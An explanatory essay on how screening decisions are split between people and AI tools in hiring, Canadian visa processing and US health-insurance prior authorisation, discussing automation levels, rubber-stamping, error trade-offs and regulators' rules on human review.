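# Dividing Decisions Between People and AI in Hiring and Other Screening

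## What is decided in a screening workflow, and what can be handed to a machine?

Screening means sorting many applicants into those who go forward and those who do not. Employers screen people for jobs, immigration authorities screen visa applications, and health insurers screen requests to pay for treatment. A screening workflow is the series of stages in this process. At each stage, an applicant advances, is rejected or waits for a closer look. Software has long helped with filing, and AI tools now help with judging applicants too. The decision autonomy of these tools, meaning how far their output takes effect without a person deciding the case, differs between employers and between the stages of one employer's process.

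Employers mostly turn to these tools because they receive so many applications. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, observes in its *Introduction* to a 2026 report on automated recruitment that candidates now use generative AI to produce applications with less effort, so employers receive more of them, and the applications may reflect the candidate less well. Human Resources Director's trade-press report *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) describes employers responding with AI of their own. Employers are likely to use these tools more, as the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of employers expected to increase their use of AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

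### From application to offer

Recruiters call the hiring process a funnel because many people apply and few are hired. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places.

Screening can start before anyone applies. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, look for suitable people in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 a recommender system has scored how well the text of each CV matches the text of the job advertisement and shown the recruiter the highest-scoring CVs. The recruiter can work through that list, ignore it, or add people by keyword search. For an average job the recruiter views about 106 CVs, clicks on about 24 and contacts about 23 people.

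When people apply for a job themselves, the first filter is often a handful of yes-or-no questions, which some employers call "kill questions". They might ask whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds the required licence. A wrong answer means rejection, but the ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing about the person. That view is reasonable for the right to work, but less so for the "other qualifications or skills" that employers also ask about this way, since somebody had to judge that the job really needs them.

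Other tools evaluate candidates. Among the employers the ICO spoke to, some tools scored CVs and written answers, some scored behaviour in games or psychometric tests, and some scored interview transcripts. A few predicted personality from the language and tone of a candidate's speech in a video interview. The ICO saw no tools that used biometric data to detect emotion. It had picked employers who seemed likely to use AI hiring tools, so its findings describe how users work but do not measure how common they are. Most of the automation came early in the process, before a candidate had dealt with a person. Software may therefore have settled who is on the shortlist before a manager reviews it and makes an offer.

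A tool can extract facts such as years of experience or a degree from an applicant's file, score the file against the job's requirements, rank it against other files, or recommend an outcome. Unlike a score, which can depend on one applicant alone, a rank depends on who else applied. The applicant's position changes only when the tool goes further and advances or rejects them.

### How a score becomes a decision

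On paper the line between recommending and rejecting is clear. In practice a score crosses it easily, and an employer may not notice.

The simplest way to turn scores into decisions is for the employer to set a cut-off. The software may then reject an application that scores below it before any recruiter has looked at it. The employer's only decision in such a case is where to set the cut-off.

Habit is the other way across, and it is harder to see. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* there is a case study of a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and also gives the hiring manager the candidate's full answers. The manager's training was to review every score. The manager in fact concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. No threshold exists anywhere in the software. The manager has created one by running out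 of attention, and the red label now works as a rejection. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's output without considering whether it is right, and it treats the red candidates' rejections as fully automated. (UK law asks whether there was "meaningful human involvement", roughly whether someone able to change the outcome really considered the case.)

Whether a tool makes the decisions therefore depends on what happens to applications with low scores, and very little on how the product is labeled. A vendor may sell a tool as decision support, and it may have been harmless in that role in the vendor's own trials, but an employer with 10,000 applications can still use it to make the decisions.

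A score also depends on earlier human choices, including what the tool should look for. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of defining a good employee as the one who sells most or the one who is never late. If poorer people live further from work and so arrive late more often, the second definition gives them lower scores even when they do the job better. The study also describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program to sort applicants based on admission files from earlier years. The earlier selectors had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced that bias.

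Jobindex's recommender has a milder version of the same difficulty. It learned from whether people contacted by recruiters responded positively or negatively to the job on offer. Kaya and Bogers note that the company does not know whether those people then got the job. The score is therefore closer to a prediction of who will be interested in a job than of who will do it well. That may be what a recruitment agency wants, but an employer would be wrong to treat the score as a measure of ability.

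### Levels of automation

Engineers faced the problem of dividing work between a person and a computer long before recruiters did. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the best-known way of describing the division, a scale of ten levels that runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Researchers still use it. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorted data-analysis systems by the same ten levels and found only five in use.

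Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives a shorter, nine-level version written for air traffic controllers. The left and middle columns below follow his list, and the right column adapts it to hiring.

| Level | What the computer does | What this would look like in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A recruiter reads every CV unaided |
| 2 | Suggests many options | The tool lists possible matches |
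| 3 | Puts the options in order | The tool ranks all applicants |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The tool marks each file "advance" or "reject" |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Rejection emails go out when the recruiter clicks |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Rejection emails go out on Friday unless the recruiter stops them |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The recruiter gets a list of those rejected |
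| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The list exists if the recruiter asks for it |
| 9 | Acts and ignores the person | The recruiter never learns who applied |

For screening, the step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the ladder, because it changes what happens when a recruiter does nothing. Even with the same software, recommendation and recruiter, a file that nobody opens stays where it is at level 5 but becomes a rejection at level 6. Recruiters with too many files leave many unopened, so the choice of default decides a lot of cases.

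*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4 in the table) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. It accepts high levels of automation where uncertainty and risk are low. This guidance is for aviation systems and applies to hiring only by analogy, but it helps distinguish screening tasks that employers tend to treat alike. A personality score drawn from a video interview involves far more uncertainty than a right-to-work question, and a system that rejected candidates based on that score would be operating well above the level the FAA recommends.

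A single number for a whole system, however, hides differences between its parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each of these four functions can have its own level of automation. A hiring tool might extract facts from every CV and score every CV without help, leave the choice to a recruiter, and then send the emails automatically. That tool could accurately be called "highly automated", but an applicant could not tell from the label that a recruiter had turned them down.

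A deeper complaint about the ladder is that it has only one dimension, so every gain for the machine is a loss for the person. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) therefore calls it "mind-limiting" and proposes two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control, with designers aiming high on both. In screening, a tool can score every applicant while the recruiter has the power to reopen any file, see why it scored low and move the cut-off. But the manager in the red, amber and green case had powers too, and the control a design offers can go unused in daily work.

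### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often use a coarser vocabulary, which Kaya and Bogers take from earlier work by Methnani and colleagues. A person is *in the loop* when they influence every decision the system makes, *on the loop* when they supervise the system and step in as needed, and *out of the loop* when they have no part in its operation. Keeping people out of the loop suits cases such as collision detection, where a human would react too slowly. Levels 1 to 5 in the table roughly correspond to in the loop, 6 and 7 to on the loop, and 8 and 9 to out of the loop. Sheridan warns that staying in the loop or leaving it is "not a binary choice".

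Kaya and Bogers class Jobindex as having a person in the loop because its recruiters take part from the job advertisement onwards and are responsible for the final list. That description is fair for the 23 or so people who get a call, but it hardly applies to someone whose CV neither the recommender nor the recruiter's own search brought up, because no person considered that CV for that job.

The red, amber and green case shows the same split more sharply. For a green candidate, a manager reads the answers and weighs them against the score. This is shared control, an arrangement in which both the AI and a person can affect the outcome of the same case, and it sits at about level 4. For a red candidate, the manager just clicks to approve the rejection. This is formally level 5, approval, but in practice it is closer to level 7, because the manager learns of the rejection without having considered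 it. The employer has in effect built a semi-autonomous system, one that decides some cases or kinds of outcome alone and passes the rest to people, but may sincerely believe that a manager decides every case.

Describing a screening system takes at least two levels of automation, one for accepting applicants and one for rejecting them. The technology doesn't determine which should be higher. An employer could let the tool advance strong applicants by itself and require a person to make every rejection, or do the reverse.

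### Two kinds of error, and the hours it takes to find them

A made-up example shows what is at stake in that choice. An employer has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are suitable. Its tool advances 150 people and rejects 850. At three minutes a file, the result looks like this:

| | Suitable | Not suitable | Total | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 70 | 80 | 150 | 7.5 hours |
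| Rejected | 30 | 820 | 850 | 42.5 hours |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 50 hours |

The 80 unsuitable people the tool advanced are false acceptances, and the 30 suitable people it turned away are false rejections. Both terms depend on what the employer means by "suitable", and in real screening, nobody has the figures in the first two columns.

The tool classifies 890 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, or 89%, but a tool that rejected everybody would classify 900 correctly. When few applicants are suitable, overall accuracy is close to useless as a guide, and the two kinds of error should be counted separately. Here the tool rejects 30% of the suitable applicants and advances about 9% of the unsuitable ones.

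False rejections are also harder to find than false acceptances. More than half of the advanced files are mistakes, so a reviewer who never errs needs under six minutes of reading per false acceptance. Only about one in 28 rejected files is a mistake, so the same reviewer needs 85 minutes per false rejection. An employer short of time will naturally check the 150 advanced files.

Suppose the recruiter still sets aside ten hours for the rejected pile, enough to read 200 files and leave 650 unread. If the emails go out on Friday unless somebody objects, 650 people are rejected without a person reading their files. If the recruiter picked the 200 at random, about 23 of those 650 people were suitable. If the emails need approval, the 650 wait until the recruiter finds another 32.5 hours or starts approving rejections without reading the files.

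## Why might a machine be allowed to accept people but not to reject them?

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lets software approve parts of a visa application but leaves every refusal to an officer. A growing number of US states have a similar rule for health insurers, which may use AI to approve treatment faster but need a clinician to deny it. Giving a machine more autonomy to accept than to reject makes sense if a wrong yes does less harm than a wrong no. That is often true, but it depends on the kind of screening, and it is less clear in hiring.

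### Why a wrong rejection may be worse than a wrong acceptance

Wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections harm different people. An employer that interviews an unsuitable applicant loses about an hour. If it rejects a suitable one, the applicant loses the chance of a job, while the employer usually finds someone else suitable. The employer therefore has a strong reason to set its tool to avoid false acceptances and only a weak reason to worry about false rejections. The incentive is even clearer in health insurance, where the insurer pays for treatment it approves by mistake and the patient goes without treatment it denies by mistake. Requiring a person to make the rejections forces the organisation to spend staff time on an error it could otherwise ignore.

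An acceptance is also easier to reverse than a rejection. An employer can drop a candidate after a bad interview. Canadian officers can cancel a visa or permit after issuing it, and IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing on expired and cancelled visas, describes a January 2025 regulatory change that specified when they may do so. A refused visitor can apply again, but the wedding or birth they meant to attend will not be delayed for them, and an employer usually won't hold a vacancy open for a rejected applicant.

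For the early stages of hiring, the best argument is probably that later stages check only the people the tool accepts. Anyone it wrongly advances still has to get through an interview, just as anyone who gets a Canadian visa by mistake still has to satisfy a border officer on arrival. People it wrongly rejects leave the process without another check. The argument is weaker towards the end of the process. If a tool sent out job offers, there would be little except the probation period to catch its mistakes.

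Employers are also more likely to notice a false acceptance than a false rejection, because they see how a bad hire performs but don't learn how a rejected applicant would have done. Researchers call this problem selective labels. The argument is weaker for visas, because wrong approvals are also hard to detect. According to IRCC, officers refuse the vast majority of unsuccessful visitors because they doubt that the person would leave Canada on time. A wrong approval is therefore usually a visitor who overstays. Canada has no traditional exit control, and IRCC admits that its exit records take a lot of manual work to aggregate, so it cannot easily tell how often visitors overstay.

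Wrongly accepting someone is not always the safer error. A hospital that hires an unqualified nurse puts patients at risk, and they had no part in the decision. The harm may be permanent and may occur before anyone notices the mistake. In such cases, the arguments above support having a person check acceptances too.

### How Canada's visa tools work

IRCC started using a model on visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, when their numbers were growing quickly. It extended the approach to all visitor visa applications from abroad in January 2022, as IRCC (2022) announced at the time. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains the general process, and Laferrière and McPherson (2019), in *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*, gave figures for the China pilot. An application goes through these steps:

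1. The software checks whether the model can handle the application. In the pilot, 62% of online applications went through the model and the other 38% went to an officer.
2. The model sorts the applications it can handle by complexity. About 40% of all online applications came out as low complexity, 11% as medium and 12% as high.
3. The tool approves the eligibility of the low-complexity applicants, meaning that they meet the conditions for the visa. A typical example is someone whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.
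4. Officers read the remaining files and decide eligibility themselves.
5. An officer checks whether each applicant is admissible, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the tool's approval at this point.

The tool cannot refuse anybody or recommend a refusal. Its approval of eligibility stands unless an officer overturns it, which puts approvals at about level 6 on the ladder of automation levels, while refusals stay near level 1. Processing a low-complexity file took 6 minutes 48 seconds before the pilot and 52 seconds with the model.

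The rules come from thousands of past officer decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a University of Toronto study by Das, Ahmed and colleagues, reports that the model is a decision tree, a series of if-then questions that a person can follow. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Officers do not see the rules or the tool's analysis of a file, which should make it harder for them to rely on either. IRCC also checks the tool's approvals by sending a certain percentage of them to full human review instead, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). This is a sensible check, and it works partly because officers decide all the other files anyway, so people see both files the tool picked for approval and files it did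 not.

A 2021 internal playbook from Canada's immigration department (IRCC) contains a reason for letting machines accept people but not reject them that does not depend on how harmful each kind of error is. *Immigration department's internal 'playbook' reveals vision for use of AI* (Balakrishnan, 2022) quotes its advice to staff that "automation is ill-advised" if reasonable minds may differ about a case. Few officers would disagree about a returning visitor with a clean record, but they might well disagree about whether a first-time visitor will go home. The clear cases in visa work are therefore mostly approvals.

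The playbook also raises concerns about applicants "gaming the system", to which automatic acceptance is especially vulnerable. Somebody who knows the rule for approval can write an application to fit it, and no officer will read the eligibility part. IRCC keeps its rules secret for this reason. An employer would find gaming harder to prevent, because applicants can use generative AI to match the wording of a job advertisement without knowing any secret rules.

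In some Canadian programmes, software can decide more than it can for visitor visas. Travellers who do not need a visa may still need an electronic travel authorisation (eTA). According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software can approve an eTA applicant's eligibility and admissibility and make the final decision to approve. The same was possible under an emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians. Officers wrote the rules for both programmes, but no officer decides the applications that the software approves.

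IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, also describes a tool that looks for problems. Since 2023, this software has searched for patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud, and IRCC uses the patterns to select new applications for extra verification. The results do not go directly to the officer deciding the case, and IRCC added a two-step human process to guard against officers refusing people simply because the software selected them. IRCC's tools never refuse anyone, but extra verification can still make a refusal more likely.

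### US laws on insurance denials

US health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before giving a treatment. Insurers already seem keener to automate approvals than denials. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports a survey of 93 insurance companies by state insurance regulators. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve requests and 12% to deny them. The 12% figure may be too low, because insurers were describing their own conduct to regulators while patients were suing over automated denials.

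The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, treats approvals and denials separately. Insurers may use AI to help review requests, "including expedited approvals", but they may not deny cover on grounds of medical necessity "solely on the output of an artificial intelligence system". A licensed clinician or other regulated professional competent in the clinical issues must review and approve the denial. The Act has no such requirement for approvals, and its protection does not cover denials based entirely on other grounds, such as a treatment the plan excludes.

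Colorado's legislators gave two main reasons in the Act. The better one is that qualified clinicians should be accountable for denials. A patient who gets the treatment rarely needs anyone to answer for the decision. The other is that AI cannot comprehend the breadth of human experience, including grief, fear and hope. This is not a very good argument for treating approvals and denials differently, because AI would lack that understanding in both cases.

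Arizona has a similar rule, written in two sentences that never mention AI. Section 20-3407 of the state's statutes, *Denial of prior authorization; review of prior authorization*, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a denial involving medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The section came into force on 1 July 2026. Its sponsor, Julie Willoughby, said it keeps medical decisions with "a doctor, not a computer", Fox News reported, but the wording also covers recommendations from a junior employee or an outside firm. Because the rule doesn't have to define AI, it may last longer than laws that do.

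In both states the clinician reviews "the denial", which implies that a proposed denial already exists. Software could have produced it, in which case the clinician would only be approving or stopping a machine's recommendation (level 5) rather than deciding the case afresh.

Other states passed related laws in 2026. The table draws on *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (National Law Review, 2026).

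| State | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Insurers report every quarter how many requests they denied and whether they used AI to do it | 1 June 2026 |
| Washington | Only a licensed health professional may deny a request for lack of medical necessity | 11 June 2026 |
| Indiana | AI alone may not downcode a claim (pay for a cheaper service than the one billed) unless a professional reviews the medical record | 1 July 2026 |
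| Iowa | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama | Insurers using AI must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and certify each year that the AI does not rely on group data | 1 October 2026 |
| Georgia | AI may take part in decisions, but a denial needs a clinician's review | 1 January 2027 |
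| Utah | Whoever denies a request must use independent medical judgment, and insurers must disclose their use of AI | 1 January 2027 |

Silverboard and colleagues see one principle behind these laws: an insurer may use AI to help with its work but not as the sole basis for denying care. States differ on how much help they allow. A 2025 Texas law bans AI from making any denial based on medical necessity and lets insurers use it only for administrative support and fraud detection, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. Georgia expressly allows AI to take part in decisions.

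### What happens to people the tool does not approve

An objection to the Canadian arrangement is that it can harm people without refusing them. If the software speeds up some applications, the others stay in a slower queue, and an officer may treat them with more suspicion.

Das and colleagues studied this by comparing official documents with applicants' accounts. The documents were IRCC's impact assessment of the visitor visa tool and the National Research Council's review. The accounts came from 3,227 posts on five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. The researchers grouped the posts by topic with clustering software and read the relevant groups closely. Only three of the 42 groups, containing about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas.

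The people in these discussions were mostly trying to work out what IRCC wanted. They compared bank balances, asked whether a US visa would speed things up, and used each other's waiting times to predict their own. One pregnant user wanted her parents in Canada for the birth in November. IRCC had already refused them once, and she feared another refusal would hurt their later chances. Das and colleagues argue that waiting is itself a harm, which IRCC overlooked when it rated the tool's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". They add that the tool mainly saves time for applicants who were already low-risk.

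The study is good evidence of how delays affect people, but much weaker evidence about the tool. It did not compare waiting times with and without the tool, and the people posting could not know whether the tool had affected their files. Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative of public opinion.

Whether the slower group loses out depends a lot on how IRCC uses the time it saves. Suppose the pilot's figures applied to 1,000 applications, 400 of them low-complexity. Saving 5 minutes 56 seconds on each of those 400 would free almost 40 hours of officers' time. If officers spent that time on the other 600 files, each file would get nearly four extra minutes, and the people the tool did not approve would be better off than before. If the department employed fewer officers instead, those people would gain nothing. IRCC says it wants officers to concentrate on complex cases,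 which is the better use of the time, but this is a staffing decision that the tool's design does not guarantee.

Officers' suspicion of the files the tool doesn't approve is harder to deal with. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason for refusal. It adds that officers still approve most of the applications the tool passes to them for visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada. That is plausible, because the approval rate for visitors renewing from inside Canada was 88% in the first nine months of 2025. It cannot be true for visitor visas from abroad. The overall approval rate for those was 49%, and it must be lower among the files left after the tool has taken out some of the easiest approvals. If the tool cleared 20 applications in every 100 and all of those people got visas, officers would approve only 29 of the other 80, or 36%. An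 officer who spends all day on such files may come to expect a refusal, even without seeing the tool's analysis.

Immigration lawyers describe something like this in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Yameena Ansari points out that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application, and argues that a high-risk flag makes them look for reasons to refuse. She calls this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubts. But she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Either flags rarely reach officers or officers rarely write them down, and it is unclear from the notes which. IRCC replies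 that its officers assess every application fairly regardless of the applicant's country, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

A model that learns its rules from past decisions can also learn the bias in them. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was one reason why IRCC had approved as few as 27% of study permit applications from French-speaking Africans. IRCC's published list shows no automatic approval for study permits. But if officers had been similarly biased over visitor visas, a model trained on their decisions would rarely class the affected applicants as routine. It would never refuse them, but it would send them to the same officers while other people got quick approvals. New Canadian Media found no independent review of whether the visitor visa tool has uneven results, so nobody outside IRCC can say whether this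 happens.

Some of the US laws handle the sorting problem better than IRCC's promise, which covers only refusals. Iowa and Washington restrict the use of AI alone to deny or delay a request, so an insurer there could not avoid the rule by having software approve the easy requests and leave the rest pending.

### How much review is enough?

In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objects that most of the state laws he has seen require a human to sign off on the AI's decision but don't specify what that means. Over time, he expects, people will get a little lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests. States also cannot regulate the "self-insured" health plans that many employers use; only the federal government can.

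Schwarcz is right about most of the wording, though some states have done more than others. Washington's law requires the reviewer to examine the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. If a clinician denies a request without opening the medical history, a regulator can show that the clinician broke the law. Arizona's requirement of "independent medical judgment" would be much harder to enforce, since the evidence is what the medical director was thinking. Maryland's insurance commissioner can investigate a company whose denials rise sharply.

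None of the laws described here sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Without such a limit, an insurer could give one doctor hundreds of proposed denials a day and argue that a person had reviewed them all. The rule that people must make rejections would then have little effect beyond adding a signature.

### When places are limited

In the cases discussed so far, approving one person takes nothing from another. Visitor visas work roughly this way, because each applicant has to meet a standard and the number of visas isn't fixed. But when an employer has only 40 interview slots, each slot given to one applicant is unavailable to the others, so a tool that only accepts people can still cause rejections.

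In the example of 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are suitable, suppose the employer has 40 slots and lets its tool fill 30 of them with the highest scorers, 20 of whom are suitable. A recruiter then reads the other 970 files without making a mistake and finds all 80 remaining suitable applicants. Only ten slots are left, so the recruiter has to reject 70 of them. In a visa programme with no limit on approvals, the same reviewer could have approved all 80.

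With 40 slots for 100 suitable applicants, at least 60 must miss out whoever decides. The tool raises that number to 70, because each of the ten unsuitable people it accepted took a slot from somebody suitable. When there are more suitable applicants than places, each false acceptance causes a false rejection, so it is no longer the less harmful error. The tool also changes who misses out. The 20 suitable people it accepted are certain of an interview, while the other 80 have a one in eight chance.

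If the tool filled all 40 slots, the employer could still truthfully claim that no machine had rejected anyone and that a recruiter had read all 960 remaining files. But reading them would be a waste of time, because no slots would be left.

An eligibility decision can also become a competition when numbers are limited, and some Canadian programmes have yearly targets. IRCC's *CIMM* (2026), a data summary, gives a 2026 target of 155,000 new study permits, and IRCC's published list shows that software sorts those applications but does not approve them. Family immigration has a 2026 target of 84,000 admissions, with 191,700 people already waiting. IRCC lets software approve the eligibility of routine applications from couples in this group. A quick approval may use up one of the year's places and push another family into the next year. That family waits longer but does not lose its chance,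 a milder outcome than that of the 70 applicants above.

Hiring is not always a competition either. An employer may invite everyone who meets a minimum standard to an online test, and a care provider short of staff may take every qualified applicant. Such decisions are close to eligibility decisions, so the earlier arguments for automatic acceptance apply. When places are limited, the employer can keep the tool's choices provisional until a recruiter has read the other files and compared the candidates. This protects people the tool overlooked but loses most of the speed that makes automatic acceptance attractive.

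### The cost of reading every rejection

Hiring also differs from eligibility work in how many people it turns away. The table uses approval rates for January to November 2025 from IRCC's statistical summary *SECD* (2026) and insurance figures for 2024 from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The last row covers the UK company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. The hours assume three minutes per file.

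| Type of screening | Approved | Refusals per 1,000 | Hours to read the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian eTA | 98% | 20 | 1 |
| Canadian study permit extensions | 93% | 70 | 3.5 |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation | 92% | 77 | 3.9 |
| Canadian work permit extensions | 90% | 100 | 5 |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorisation | 77% | 229 | 11.5 |
| Canadian visitor visas | 49% | 510 | 25.5 |
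| New Canadian study permits | 41% | 590 | 29.5 |
| UK apprentice and graduate places | 1% | 990 | 49.5 |

These hours are a minimum, because reviewers also have to read the files that a person eventually approves after the tool did not. The insurance refusals include partial ones, and many of them take a clinician more than three minutes to review.

When a programme approves 98% of applicants, automatic approval can remove nearly all the reading while leaving every refusal to a person. At the UK company, it would save half an hour of reading out of 50 hours. Even at a first stage that advances 150 people in 1,000, it would save 7.5 hours. An employer that automates only acceptance risks harming the people left without a slot and saves little time.

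The playbook's test of whether reasonable minds could differ also gives a different result in hiring. The clear cases are often rejections, such as an applicant without a licence that the job legally requires. Recruiters are most likely to disagree when choosing between good candidates. An employer looking for easy decisions to automate will therefore find most of them among the rejections, where a mistake harms the applicant most and the employer is least likely to discover it.

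Visitor visas are the closest to hiring of the Canadian programmes in the table where software can approve eligibility, because about half of applicants are refused. Officers make all of those refusals, and they made or confirmed around 2.4 million visitor visa decisions in eleven months. But if Moayyed's figure of under two minutes is right, the department has kept people in charge of refusals partly by giving each file very little time.

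Employers should calculate what human review would cost before ruling it out as too expensive. Reading all 9,900 unsuccessful applications at three minutes each would take the UK company 495 hours, or about twelve working weeks for one recruiter. With 100 hires, that is about five hours per person hired, or more than sixteen if each application takes ten minutes.

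## Who rejects job applicants in practice?

Few employers seem to spend those hours. In many hiring processes, people read only the applications that software scores highly, so the software in effect rejects the rest. This is the reverse of Canada's arrangement for visitor visas, though employers don't seem to have intended it. Most of the employers who spoke to the UK regulator believed their own managers were making the decisions.

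### What the UK regulator found

The best evidence is *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the ICO. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the regulator talked to more than 30 employers about their use of automation in hiring. It concluded that many employers with automated recruitment tools are probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement, although most of them thought their tools only supported decisions.

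According to the ICO, employers generally told hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and then select applicants for the next stage by hand. Employers took this manual selection as proof that a person decided, but it proves this only for the people selected. If a manager starts at the top of a dashboard of 1,000 names, considers 70, picks 40 and stops, the 930 the manager never considered are rejected because of where the software ranked them.

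The regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, and in some cases managers did not intervene at all. Employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

In the ICO's red, amber and green case, the manager rejects the red candidates by hand too. The ICO still counts those rejections as automated because the manager is only applying the tool's result.

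The manager reviews some of the amber candidates, and the ICO does not classify their rejections as human or automated. By its reasoning, two amber candidates could apply for the same job on the same day, and one could get a human decision and the other an automated one, depending on how busy the manager was, without either knowing which they got.

For contrast, the ICO describes a recruiter whose tool ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions. The recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult the CVs, and then decides who progresses. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. The software could be identical in both cases, but the second recruiter reads the answers of people near the bottom of the ranking.

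The regulator therefore wants human involvement to cover every candidate at a given stage, "not just those who score highly". Employers may instead let the tool decide, but they must then treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards, such as a way to get a human review. For example, an employer could automate an early test under those safeguards and have people consider everyone who reaches the interview stage. If a manager looked closely at only the best test results, the employer could not treat all the decisions at that stage as human.

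The ICO does not count choosing what a hiring tool looks for, and how much weight to give it, as human involvement in a decision, because that work happens long before anyone applies and cannot change the result for a particular applicant. This is right as a test of whether anyone considered the applicant. But the people who set the weights probably had more influence over who got rejected than the manager who made the final click, so an employer that wants fewer wrong rejections should review their work too.

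Having a person review every candidate is expensive, and the ICO acknowledges that employers buy these tools to reduce human labour. If a recruiter has to read all the answers, the tool can still rank them and make the scoring more consistent, but it saves much less time. Employers with many applicants may well decide it is cheaper to admit that the tool rejects people and provide the safeguards.

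### What the mistake costs the people rejected

An employer that thinks its managers decide every case has no reason to set up protections against automated decisions. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that employers that automatically rejected low-scoring candidates lacked clear safeguards. Two employers did offer human review of decisions, but as a general way to settle disputes.

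One employer, unlike some others, understood what its tool did. It used a chatbot to hold first interviews, score them and decide on its own who got a face-to-face interview. The employer told candidates by email that they could ask for a person to intervene, but it had no procedure for handling those requests.

Employers also almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The regulator could not explain why. Candidates may not have known there was anything to contest. The ICO gives an example of an automatic rejection email that does not mention human review or any way to challenge the result. The rarity of complaints is not evidence that an employer's tool rejects the right people.

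Employers told the ICO that hiring was faster, that candidates did better in the final stages, and that staff stayed longer because the early filter had found the "right" people. These results cover only the applicants the tools let through, so they don't rule out that the tools also turned away many who would have done just as well.

### How far the findings can be generalised

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO says its work was not an audit or investigation. The ICO names no employers or tools. It looked at how organisations work and did not study outcomes, so it describes no actual cases of harm and cannot say how many suitable people the tools rejected.

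The ICO approached likely users of these tools, so automated rejection looks more common in its report than it is across the economy, but employers with the worst practices had good reason not to volunteer. *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), an ICO news release, comes closest to a count. It reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be using automated decisions about candidates, and that all 16 committed to act on its recommendations. If they all belonged to the group of more than 30, up to about half of that group was likely to be using such decisions.

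The findings also fit what the regulator saw when it audited developers of recruitment tools in 2024. It warned then that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions, even though many developers had not designed or marketed the scores for that purpose. Its later conversations with employers suggest that employers are doing this.

### What employers say in surveys

Surveys give percentages, but companies with something to sell ran most of them. The figure the ICO quotes comes from Zinc, which sells background checks. Among the 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals Zinc surveyed, 37% automate rejections entirely and 47% use AI to move candidates forward. These results appear in The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters* and in *The robots are hiring* (Jones, October 2025).

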